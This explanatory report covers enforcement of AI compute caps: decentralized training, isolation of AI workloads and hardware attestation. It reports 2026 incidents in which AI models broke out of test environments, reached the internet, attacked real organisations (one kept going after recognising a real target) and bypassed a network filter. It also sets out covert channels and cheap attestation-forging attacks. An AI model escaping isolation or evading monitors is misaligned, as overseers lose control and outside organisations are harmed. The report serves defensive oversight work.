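Splitting is also a problem for the FlexHEG log if the parts never exchange data during training. A developer could train several models separately and later combine them as modules of a larger system. Petrie and colleagues concede that the guarantee processors would have no straightforward way to recognise this. They expect smaller modules to limit how capable the system can become, and suggest setting limits low enough to account for this kind of splitting. They also propose that developers report the purpose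 of each run, so that a regulator could look for many similar runs happening at the same time.

### Training over slow links

Cluster ceilings and bandwidth limits rely on large training runs needing fast links. In ordinary training, each group of chips holding a copy of the model shares its proposed changes with the other groups after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over typical home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

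DiLoCo, a method Google researchers published in 2023, reduces the traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, traffic falls by a factor of 500 and the model is only slightly worse. Developers can also compress the changes before sending them.

More copies make the method less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight reduces quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 copies suggests the developer would need six times as much compute as in a single data centre.

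The largest documented run of this kind is probably the training of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, and could join or leave during the run. They compressed the changes by a factor of more than 146. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre. It did slightly worse on some other tests. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and the two models had different training data, so the comparison shows that the method works at this size but not how much it reduces quality.

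Rahman puts the run at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's limit and a twentieth of 10^25. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 accelerators. By the speeds Rahman lists for that generation, eight equal about 18 H100s, so MIRI's ceiling would have covered even the smallest sites. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) claim in *DiLoCoX* to have trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over links of one gigabit per second, but a model's size alone doesn't show how much computation went into it.

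At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest internet-based training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. The compute used in internet-based runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends held, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because independent developers would struggle to gather enough chips.

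But a cap of 10^25 FLOP is well below the compute used to train frontier models. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. An AI network that sustained that speed for 100 days could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a study of how to govern such training, cites evidence that low-communication methods become more effective as models get larger.

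Large companies have a different reason to train across sites, since a single site may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. In tests reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), training across separate sites was about as fast as training at one, while the ordinary method was more than 10 to 20 times slower. A regulator can easily find data centres of this size, but it is harder to tell whether they are working on the same model. The FlexHEG log would record this, while a ceiling for each site would not.

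Rahman concludes from a simulation that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold with clusters too small to need registration, though at a higher cost. This is a serious criticism of the draft agreement from MIRI, where Rahman works. The exact costs are uncertain because the experiments behind the simulation used models of at most 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies.

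He proposes defining a cluster by memory as well as speed. A site would have to register if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Each site would then have to train a smaller model or share one with other sites, which needs more communication. He expects this to raise the cost of an illegal 10^25 FLOP run by about half, but not to prevent it. He therefore also recommends chip registries, inspections at short notice and rewards for whistleblowers, since a run with many sites needs many people to install and maintain them.

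Rahman also expects the fixed set to block training between sites. That depends on how much bandwidth the fixed set leaves open, because DiLoCo and its successors can in theory work with thousands of times less bandwidth than a data centre normally provides.

### Chips outside the scheme

All four rules apply only to chips that carry the mechanism or appear in a register. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that an international body register chip factories, AI chips and data centres. They accept that small amounts of unregistered compute would remain but expect the scheme to still cover the most powerful models.

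How much compute can be left off a register depends on the cap. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI compute at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. If a register covered 99.9 percent of it, the unregistered chips would equal 15,700 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation in BF16, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in 19 days. They would probably belong to many owners, so this is a worst case, but it shows that very good coverage isn't enough by itself. Developers can also mix different kinds of chip in one run. Rahman warns that they could add older, unregistered chips to registered ones and pass a threshold without the regulator noticing.

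### Computation after training

A training cap also leaves out the computation spent on each answer, which accounted for part of o1's lead over GPT-4o in the earlier comparison. Over a model's lifetime, this computation is usually within a factor of ten of the compute used in training, according to research Rahman cites.

Inference can also account for most of the compute used in training, especially in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the better of its attempts at a problem. The company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way over the internet. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. The generating machines could use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they didn't need fast links. As this kind of training grows, cluster ceilings and bandwidth limits will probably restrict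 a smaller share of total compute.

The FlexHEG log would handle inference better. The log for each answer would count the FLOP used to train the model and to produce the answer, which is close to what Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP covers. But an accelerator that serves customers all day would keep adding to its count, because any earlier work could in principle have affected the next answer. To keep ordinary service from using up the cap, the operator would have to restart the accelerator periodically and reload the model with a signed record of its training FLOP.

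### A fixed cap loosens over time

Better algorithms would weaken even a perfectly enforced cap by reducing the compute needed to train a given model. If efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train when a cap of 10^25 FLOP takes effect will need only 10^25 FLOP two years later, and the cap will then permit it.

Rahman takes the threefold rate for language models from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The rate covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, so improvements in later stages would add to it. The image-recognition study that Aguirre cites found a factor of 2.5. For a world in which MIRI's agreement restricts AI research, Rahman assumes a factor of 1.5, based on correspondence with the agreement's drafters rather than on measurements.

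| Efficiency gain per year | What 10^25 FLOP is worth after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.3 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^25 |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^26 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^27 |

The regulator can lower the cap to compensate. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could require an update about every three months, and each update could contain a new cap. The cap would have to fall by 24 percent each quarter to offset a threefold annual gain, or by 10 percent each quarter to offset a 1.5-fold annual gain.

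Much smaller clusters could also reach a lower cap. After five years at the threefold rate, the cap would be about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s running in FP8 at full speed would reach in 15 days.

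## Isolating an AI workload from networks

A cap on cluster size works only if separate clusters can't pool their work, and some training methods now need so little communication that a slow link is enough. A regulator might therefore want to cut a cluster off from all outside networks. AI developers also have a reason to isolate their workloads: to keep an AI agent from reaching systems it isn't meant to access. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had reached the internet from environments the companies believed were isolated.

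Isolation doesn't limit computation, since chips calculate just as fast without an outside connection. It also makes a compute cap harder to supervise, because a regulator would read the meters over the same links that an AI agent could misuse.

### Air gaps, firewalls, sandboxes and offline modes

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an air gap as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only by hand, under human control. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* also rules out wireless connections. To move data, someone copies it to a USB drive or similar device and carries it across.

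People often use the word "isolated" for weaker arrangements:

- A firewall examines the traffic on a link and blocks whatever its rules forbid. The link still exists, so the protection depends on the rules and on the firewall's own code.
- A sandbox is a restricted environment for running code. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, which carry out the actions a model wants to take, such as editing a presentation. It turns off internet access for some tasks only.
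- An offline mode is a setting that makes a program use files already on the disk instead of downloading them.

Vendors blur the distinction further. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists "logical" and cloud air gaps alongside physical ones, and says the logical and cloud versions are easier to keep up to date but less secure. Two systems that are still joined by a cable and separated only by software don't meet NIST's first condition.

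On October 23, 2026, OpenAI said that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). The models practise on stored copies of web pages instead. *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (Exame, 2026) reports that OpenAI hasn't physically disconnected the infrastructure, which keeps the connections it needs to operate. The network is therefore heavily filtered rather than air-gapped.

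### Why a library cannot isolate a machine

Switching every library in a training program to offline mode stops those libraries from downloading models and sending usage statistics, but the server is still online, with its network cable plugged in. The kernel controls the network card and takes requests from any program, including processes that never load these libraries, such as the remote login service. The management controller also has its own network connection.

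A library's offline mode is useful for avoiding accidental downloads, but it does not stop other software on the machine from using the network.

### What each layer adds

An administrator can attach a filter to a single process so that the kernel rejects the system calls it would use to open a network connection. Unlike a library's setting, the filter stays in force even if the program contains hostile code. But it covers only that process and any others it starts. The filtered process may still be able to get a process outside the filter to open a connection, for example by leaving a file that the other process will act on.

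Linux can also give a group of processes its own network namespace, with separate interfaces, addresses and routing rules. A new namespace contains only a loopback interface, through which the processes inside can reach one another and nothing else. The administrator can leave it that way or add one filtered connection. Containers normally use network namespaces, but they share a kernel, and a flaw in it can let a process escape this isolation.

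Many AI clusters use network cards that let programs send data directly to other servers, much as a program sends commands to an accelerator through its doorbell. The kernel doesn't handle each message, so its ordinary traffic filters don't apply. To block this route, the administrator has to deny the workload access to the card.

A virtual machine without a network device is a stronger barrier, because even an AI agent that takes over the guest's kernel has no network card to use. However, the hypervisor still provides a disk, usually a console, and often a channel for exchanging data with the host. If the guest has a whole accelerator, the accelerator's direct links to other chips may also remain.

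Virtual machines and containers on one server also share parts of the processor. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents in separate environments exchanged information through small differences in the timing of the processor's cache, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. The agents had no network connection and no writable shared files. This channel could lead to the internet only if one of the environments had a connection. Running each environment on its own server would close the channel.

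Many BIOSes can disable the motherboard's built-in network ports, USB ports and wireless hardware. An agent that took over the hypervisor would then normally have to change the BIOS settings as well to use them. The BIOS may not be able to disable a network card in an expansion slot, and disabling a port for the operating system doesn't necessarily disable it for the management controller, which shares the port on some servers. An administrator can also re-enable everything.

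Finally, someone can unplug the cables and remove the network cards and wireless parts. No software can undo this, which is why Guillotine's stricter isolation levels also rely on physical disconnection. But the machine's owner can quickly reconnect it, so a regulator imposing isolation on an unwilling owner needs seals on the ports, frequent inspections or people on site.

Some isolated systems have to send or receive data without a person carrying it. They can use a data diode, which is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. In a common design, a glass fibre has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The US nuclear regulator requires either a data diode or an air gap between a reactor's safety systems and outside communications, as the security entrepreneur Erik Vaughan pointed out in a talk described in Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*.

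A data diode doesn't meet NIST's definition of an air gap, because data crosses it automatically. A diode that only lets data out keeps commands from reaching the cluster but could carry a stolen model out. If it only lets data in, it keeps the model from leaving, but new data and instructions can still reach the model.

### Paths that are easy to miss

| Path | Why people miss it | How to close it |
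|---|---|---|
| Management network | It has its own controller and often its own port | Unplug it, or keep it on a separate network with no outside link |
| Wireless parts | They are small and may be part of the main board | Remove them and scan the room for signals |
| Removable media | Carrying data across the gap is their purpose | Allow only listed drives, and check and log each use |
| Software updates | Administrators make an exception so that installations work | Carry in signed copies and store them inside |
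| Shared storage | It looks like a local disk, but other machines can write to it | Give the cluster its own storage |
| Direct links between accelerators | They aren't part of the ordinary network | Connect only chips inside the isolated cluster |

Removable media matter most for a compute cap. A model with 100 billion parameters in a 16-bit format takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A developer could train a model in one isolated cluster, then carry it to a second and continue there, without either cluster breaking its network isolation. Two clusters could even train in parallel without a network by exchanging changes to the model by courier, though a daily exchange would probably make the low-communication methods described earlier less efficient. The log of drives entering and leaving is therefore part of the compute record.

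Data can also leak without any link or drive. In September 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said on a podcast that AI models on air-gapped computers might communicate through heat. In *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He’s Right*, Dellinger (2026) accepts that this is possible but thinks other threats deserve attention first.

The data rates support Dellinger. In a 2015 experiment called BitWhisper, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used heat to send up to eight bits an hour between two computers side by side. At that rate, a 128-bit encryption key would take 16 hours to send, and the 200-gigabyte model would take about 23 million years. Other emissions, such as light and radio waves, can carry data faster, but all these methods need code already running on the isolated machine and a receiver close enough to pick up the signal.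 An AI agent inside the cluster would meet the first condition, but keeping connected machines in a different room makes the second much harder to meet.

### The 2026 failures

The failures in 2026 were simpler. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said that, at the time, sandboxes with internet access switched off could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Vaughan comments that "internet off" was a software setting on a shared cloud computer, and that the models got around it through the one service everybody had overlooked.

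The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models broke into the real systems of three organisations after a misconfiguration gave them internet access that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew about. The earliest incident dated from April, so the access went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything either. In August, OpenAI reported that a misconfigured test environment at Irregular had also exposed a real website to one of OpenAI's models (Willison, 2026).

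In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. In its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to the company's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

In each of these incidents, the company's safety measures relied on isolation that didn't exist. The technical faults were quite different, and in Anthropic's case the models needed no special skill to get out because the path was already open. The incidents show the risk of assuming that an environment is isolated because its settings are meant to isolate it. They aren't evidence against air gaps, since none of the environments had one.

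Anthropic's case also shows why telling a model that it is offline is a poor substitute for disconnecting it. The models had been told that they had no internet access, so they assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. One of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but an older one kept attacking after recognising that it had reached a real company. Anthropic thinks accurate instructions might have changed the models' behaviour, but it warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

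OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have stopped the September agent. Two layers are better than one if they fail separately, but one mistake can open both if an administrator controls them from the same configuration file. Anthropic responded in October by restricting live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

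### How to check that isolation is real

Anthropic writes that careful validation of every internet path before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. A fuller check would go as follows:

1. List every link. Someone walks through the room and records each port, cable, wireless part, drive, management controller and storage system, along with every service that the machines can reach. Links that nobody needs come out.
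2. Try to connect from inside. The tester sets up a server outside and tries to reach it from every place where untrusted code might run, including the program, the container, the virtual machine and the host. The attempts should cover supporting services, such as the one that translates web addresses into numerical ones.
3. Watch from outside. Equipment that the workload can't alter records any traffic that leaves. The tester first opens a link on purpose, to confirm that the equipment would notice.
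4. Set off the alarm. The tester measures how long it takes for the job to stop.
5. Repeat the check after every change to the hardware, the software or the network.

Steps 2 and 3 each make up for a weakness in the other. An attempt from inside may fail only because the tester tried the wrong route, and the outside equipment may record nothing because nobody has tried to get out. The break-ins that Anthropic found involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, so an operator who only watched ordinary runs could wait a long time for a sign that a path was open.

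OpenAI tested its own isolation by telling AI agents to find a way out. Its researchers gave the agents code and hints, Exame reports, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws as well as configuration errors. This is a much harder test than running a fixed list of connection attempts, but it wasn't exhaustive. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said on October 23 that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. An operator that relies only on its own tests is likely to miss the same flaws that the system's builders missed.

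The September incident is the reason for step 4. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the automatic stop didn't work, and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Exame. Little data could pass through the agent's narrow route to the outside, but over an open link of one gigabit per second, a 200-gigabyte model could be copied out in 27 minutes.

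Repetition is the hardest step to keep up. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) summarises a post by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who explained that thousands of researchers build, change and test the company's training environments, which need many different tools and resources. Nobody can inspect a room after each change. A practical answer is to automate step 2, so that a set of connection attempts runs before every job and the job starts only if they all fail. A physical air gap needs fewer repeat checks because changing a software setting can't reconnect it.

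### What isolation costs

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. InfoCom reports that he doubted the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. OpenAI's research environments kept some of their connections, but the company still said in August that raising their security standards had brought "great cost and delays".

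OpenAI kept some links for metrics, logging and authentication, according to *OpenAI відновлює навчання ШІ, але без доступу до Інтернету* (Сизов, 2026). People outside the building also need these links to see what a cluster is doing. With a full air gap, staff on site could still watch the screens, but an alert like the one in September couldn't reach anyone elsewhere.

A regulator enforcing a compute cap would lose even more, because it couldn't read the meters remotely or locate the chips by timing their replies over a network. Monthly inspections could come too late, since the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example need only 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

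Someone would also have to carry in everything the chips need by hand. This works well for offline licences, but firmware updates are more of a burden. If guarantee processors needed a new version every three months, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, someone would have to bring updates to every isolated site four times a year. An urgent fix for a security flaw would have to wait for a courier. Each delivery also carries a storage drive across the air gap, so maintaining the cap brings back some of the risk that the gap was supposed to remove.

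A slow outward data diode could let the regulator monitor the chips again, in part. If each of the 10,000 chips sent a signed 200-byte reading every hour, the total would be about 560 bytes per second, so a diode limited to one kilobyte per second would be enough. At that speed, a 200-gigabyte model would take more than six years to leak out.

More detailed monitoring would undo this protection. In the FlexHEG design, records of each computation could reach 10 kilobytes per second per accelerator, or 100 megabytes per second for the cluster. A diode fast enough to send them out in real time could also send out the model in 33 minutes. Even the slow diode could leak a password or a short program within seconds, so the equipment at its inner end should accept only meter readings in a fixed format.

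If the readings showed that the cluster was about to pass its cap, the regulator could not send a command to stop it, because the diode would block incoming data. The regulator would have to send a person or wait for the chips' licences to run out. With the licences from Petrie's firmware example, and no spare licences in storage, the wait could last up to 18 days. At 40 percent utilisation, the 10,000 chips would perform another 6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. An isolated cluster therefore needs either short licences or a meter on the chip that stops the work without an outside command.

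## Proving that a limit is in force, and resisting physical attack

Whichever layer enforces the limit, the regulator needs evidence that the approved version is running. A meter's readings aren't enough, because altered firmware can report any number. Remote attestation supplies part of the evidence, but a series of cheap physical attacks in 2025 and 2026 showed how much its reliability depends on who has physical access to the machine.

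### How a chip proves which firmware it runs

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, defines the usual terms for remote attestation. The device that has to prove something is the "attester". A "verifier" checks its evidence for a "relying party", which decides whether to trust the device. For a compute cap, the accelerator would be the attester and the regulator would be the relying party. The regulator could also run the verifier.

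NVIDIA has published few details of how its GPUs do this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the process on an H100 by intercepting messages between the chip and NVIDIA's software. A regulator could use the same process to check for a limit in the firmware:

1. Device key. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into the chip's fuses. Each chip has a different one. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU.
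2. Measurement. When the chip starts, code in read-only memory begins the secure boot. The chip calculates hashes of its firmware and settings, which engineers call measurements.
3. Attestation key. The chip combines its secret with some of the firmware measurements to produce a second key pair, which it will use to sign reports. The device key signs a certificate for this new key.
4. Fresh challenge. The verifier sends a random number, which the chip has to include in its report. Otherwise the owner could send an old report from before a change of firmware.
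5. Signature. The chip returns a signed report with 64 measurement records. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
6. Comparison. The verifier downloads the approved values for that firmware version and compares them with the measurements. If any differ, the chip fails.

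The regulator would approve only firmware versions that contain the limit.

The GPU driver on the owner's server passes the report to the verifier, as Intel explains in its guide to GPU attestation. An altered driver can't change the report without invalidating the signature, but it can withhold the report, so the regulator has to treat a missing one as a failure.

But a failed check doesn't prove tampering. Some H100-generation GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel, which changes their measurements. NVIDIA warns that older drivers don't recognise this repair, so they report an attestation failure. A regulator with thousands of chips to check should expect some innocent failures and have another way to investigate them, such as a site visit.

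NVIDIA also runs the services that supply the approved values and list revoked certificates, so two governments that used attestation to check on each other would both have to trust NVIDIA.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report shows that the answer came from a genuine chip and that the chip loaded approved firmware. It doesn't show that the meter measures accurately, because the hash would be the same if someone had tampered with the wires between the meter and the arithmetic units. The hash also identifies the firmware without revealing what it does. Most of NVIDIA's firmware is closed-source, so the regulator would need experts to inspect the code before approving it.

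Nor can attestation reveal chips that never answer. Ten thousand valid reports are compatible with another thousand chips in the next room.

An attestation report also doesn't show where the chip is or which machine is doing the work. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his co-researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation to a network connection. None stopped an attacker from showing the customer a genuine server and diverting the data to another machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

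Finally, an attacker who compromises a device unnoticed may still be able to make it produce valid reports. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a way for a dishonest cloud operator to forge attestation reports from AMD's server processors without physical access and with a 100 percent success rate. AMD has issued firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation on an older AMD processor. Both attacks undermined the evidence that was supposed to reveal a compromise, though neither was on an accelerator.

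### Cheap attacks on protected memory

Other attacks require access to the hardware and target the memory encryption behind confidential computing, which Intel sells as SGX and TDX, and AMD as SEV-SNP. In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers published four attacks on the connection between the processor and its memory modules. DDR5 is the generation of memory after DDR4.

| Attack | Published | Equipment cost | Systems affected |
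|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | About $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Under $200 | Intel SGX and TDX; AMD SEV-SNP to a lesser extent; all with DDR5 |

The first two costs come from eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts and think a hobbyist could do the same.

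With it, they extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. The key let them sign false reports for any Intel processor with SGX or TDX. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running AI workloads without any protection, by presenting a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that is smaller and harder to notice than earlier DDR5 equipment, which was bulky and slowed the memory down. The device runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, and the researchers used it to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. The attack requires control of the server's software and brief physical access (SC Media, *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*), both of which a machine's owner has.

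Software updates can't fix the underlying weakness. Chuang and colleagues trace it to a lighter form of encryption, which Intel adopted so that SGX could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that fixing it requires changing the processor's hardware, so servers already in use will remain vulnerable.

The manufacturers don't dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that Intel never promised to stop them. Intel says it published this limitation in 2021. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says that AMD plans no countermeasures. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from December 2025 for a flaw that also required physical access.

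The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) rejects Intel and AMD's excuse that their products aren't meant to stop physical attacks. He writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly what these products are supposed to protect against. The companies' documents do exclude it, but many customers buy the protection so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the server, and that person can usually open the case.

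Physical attacks can also target parts other than memory. *Hello Again* (2026) reports attacks on the one-way counters in some PCs' flash chips, the type of component that a licensing scheme might use to record spent allowances.

### When the owner is the adversary

In ordinary cloud security, the operator guards the building against outside attackers. Under a compute cap, the operator may be the party that the regulator wants to limit. It has unlimited time with the hardware, and its locks and guards keep out inspectors as well as thieves.

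Some blockchain services already face this problem, because strangers run the servers and can profit from cheating. Chuang and colleagues studied one, BuilderNet, which relies on TDX and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade on them undetected.

Since their disclosure, several such services have begun to accept only processors in locations known to be secure. This works for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre, but it helps a regulator only if someone other than the owner controls access to the room.

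The attacks are worst for meters that depend on the server's main processor. One way to reconcile confidential computing with a cap was to put the meter inside the protected virtual machine and have it send out a signed total, but on the affected Intel servers, an owner could forge that total with equipment costing less than $1,000.

A meter inside the accelerator is better protected against physical attack. An H100's memory is in the same package as the chip, and Gu and colleagues consider opening the package and probing the connections technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. TEE.fail did not extract a GPU's key. It used a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. A regulator that expected one report from each registered chip and checked the signatures on its own server would see the same chip's identity twice.

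This is not a guarantee. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's confidential computing excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and Ansari quotes RAND's warning that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

### Tamper-evident, tamper-resistant and tamper-responding hardware

People often call a proposed chip "tamper-proof", but engineers distinguish three kinds of protection.

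Tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that someone has interfered with it. A numbered seal across a server's case is a simple example. It doesn't stop anyone from getting in, and it is useless unless somebody checks it.

Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference slow, expensive or likely to fail. The H100's dense packaging has some of this effect.

Tamper-responding hardware detects an intrusion and acts on it. For instance, the FlexHEG enclosure would erase its secret keys and could blow fuses to disable the chip permanently. Such hardware works without an inspector, but a faulty sensor could destroy an honest owner's chip.

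A cap on large training runs doesn't need perfect protection if an attacker has to defeat it on thousands of chips. The cost of attacking each chip then matters more than the cost of the first successful attack. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers at eight chips per server. One DDRop device for each server would cost about $250,000 in total, a small fraction of the price of the chips.

An attack on the accelerator's own circuits would be much more expensive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each chip takes a day of laboratory work and one attempt in ten destroys the chip. A laboratory with 100 workbenches would need 100 days for 10,000 chips and would destroy 1,000 of them. But it would need only two days for 160 chips, enough to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in six months at 40 percent utilisation.

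This calculation also assumes that success on one chip doesn't help with the next. TEE.fail showed that this assumption is false for Intel's processors, because one extracted key could sign reports for all of them. Each H100 has its own device key, but the regulator would still have to match every report to a register of chips. If it accepted any report with a genuine NVIDIA signature, an attacker could use one stolen GPU key to sign reports for any number of chips.

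### Ansari's three tiers of adversary

Ansari's survey sets a different standard of protection for each kind of adversary.

| Adversary | Realistic attacks | What the protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding costs or reporting duties | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence check | Make cheating more expensive than complying |
| Well-funded group outside government | The same, plus physical attacks on selected chips | Make cheating more expensive than complying |
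| State | Taking chips apart, or planting a weakness during design or manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

He thinks that existing techniques, such as secure boot, can in principle deal with the companies. The second tier is harder because commercially available tools can measure a chip's power use to learn its secrets, or disturb its power supply to make a check fail. Ansari doubts that Petrie's small off-switch blocks have enough room for defences against both kinds of attack.

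A state can alter individual chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to alter thousands. This judgement is convincing for a cap of 10^25 FLOP, but much less so for a cap that 160 chips can reach in six months. Ansari worries more about a weakness introduced at the factory, which would affect a whole production run.

He also rates how ready each mechanism is, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". His main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. On-chip meters, off-switches and the FlexHEG still need research and development. The mechanisms in use today, such as cloud providers' billing records, mostly suit a government that regulates companies on its own territory.

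The delay could make the mechanisms harder to require. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough chips have the mechanisms. Governments can require them partly because only a few companies make advanced chips, and Ansari fears that this may no longer be true by the time the mechanisms are ready.

The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, and he acknowledges that chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further along than the literature suggests. Physical inspection and power monitoring are important exceptions to the finding. He considers both well suited to a treaty, and both are already usable, at least in basic form.

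The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't physically prevent a country from diverting nuclear material, but it keeps accounts of the material, inspects sites and monitors them remotely, so a country that cheats runs a high risk of discovery. Ansari argues for tamper evidence on chips for the same reason. If a state attacks its own hardware, the attack should leave traces that an inspector can find later. Chips are harder to police than nuclear material in one respect, because they aren't radioactive and border detectors can't pick them up.

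### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If they choose n chips at random and a share s of all the chips has been altered, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

Suppose the owner of 10,000 H100s has altered 100 of them, so s is 0.01. With a sample of 300, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent.

| Altered chips out of 10,000 | Sample of 30 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
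|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 100 (1%) | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The size of the data centre hardly affects how many chips need to be sampled. A sample of 300 would work just as well for 100,000 chips if 1 percent of them were altered.

The lower the cap, the more chips inspectors need to sample, because fewer altered chips are enough to exceed it. At 40 percent utilisation in BF16, about 1,600 altered chips could perform 10^25 uncounted FLOP in six months. That is 16 percent of the 10,000 chips, and a sample of 18 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. For MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, 160 altered chips would be enough, and inspectors would need a sample of about 190 for the same probability.

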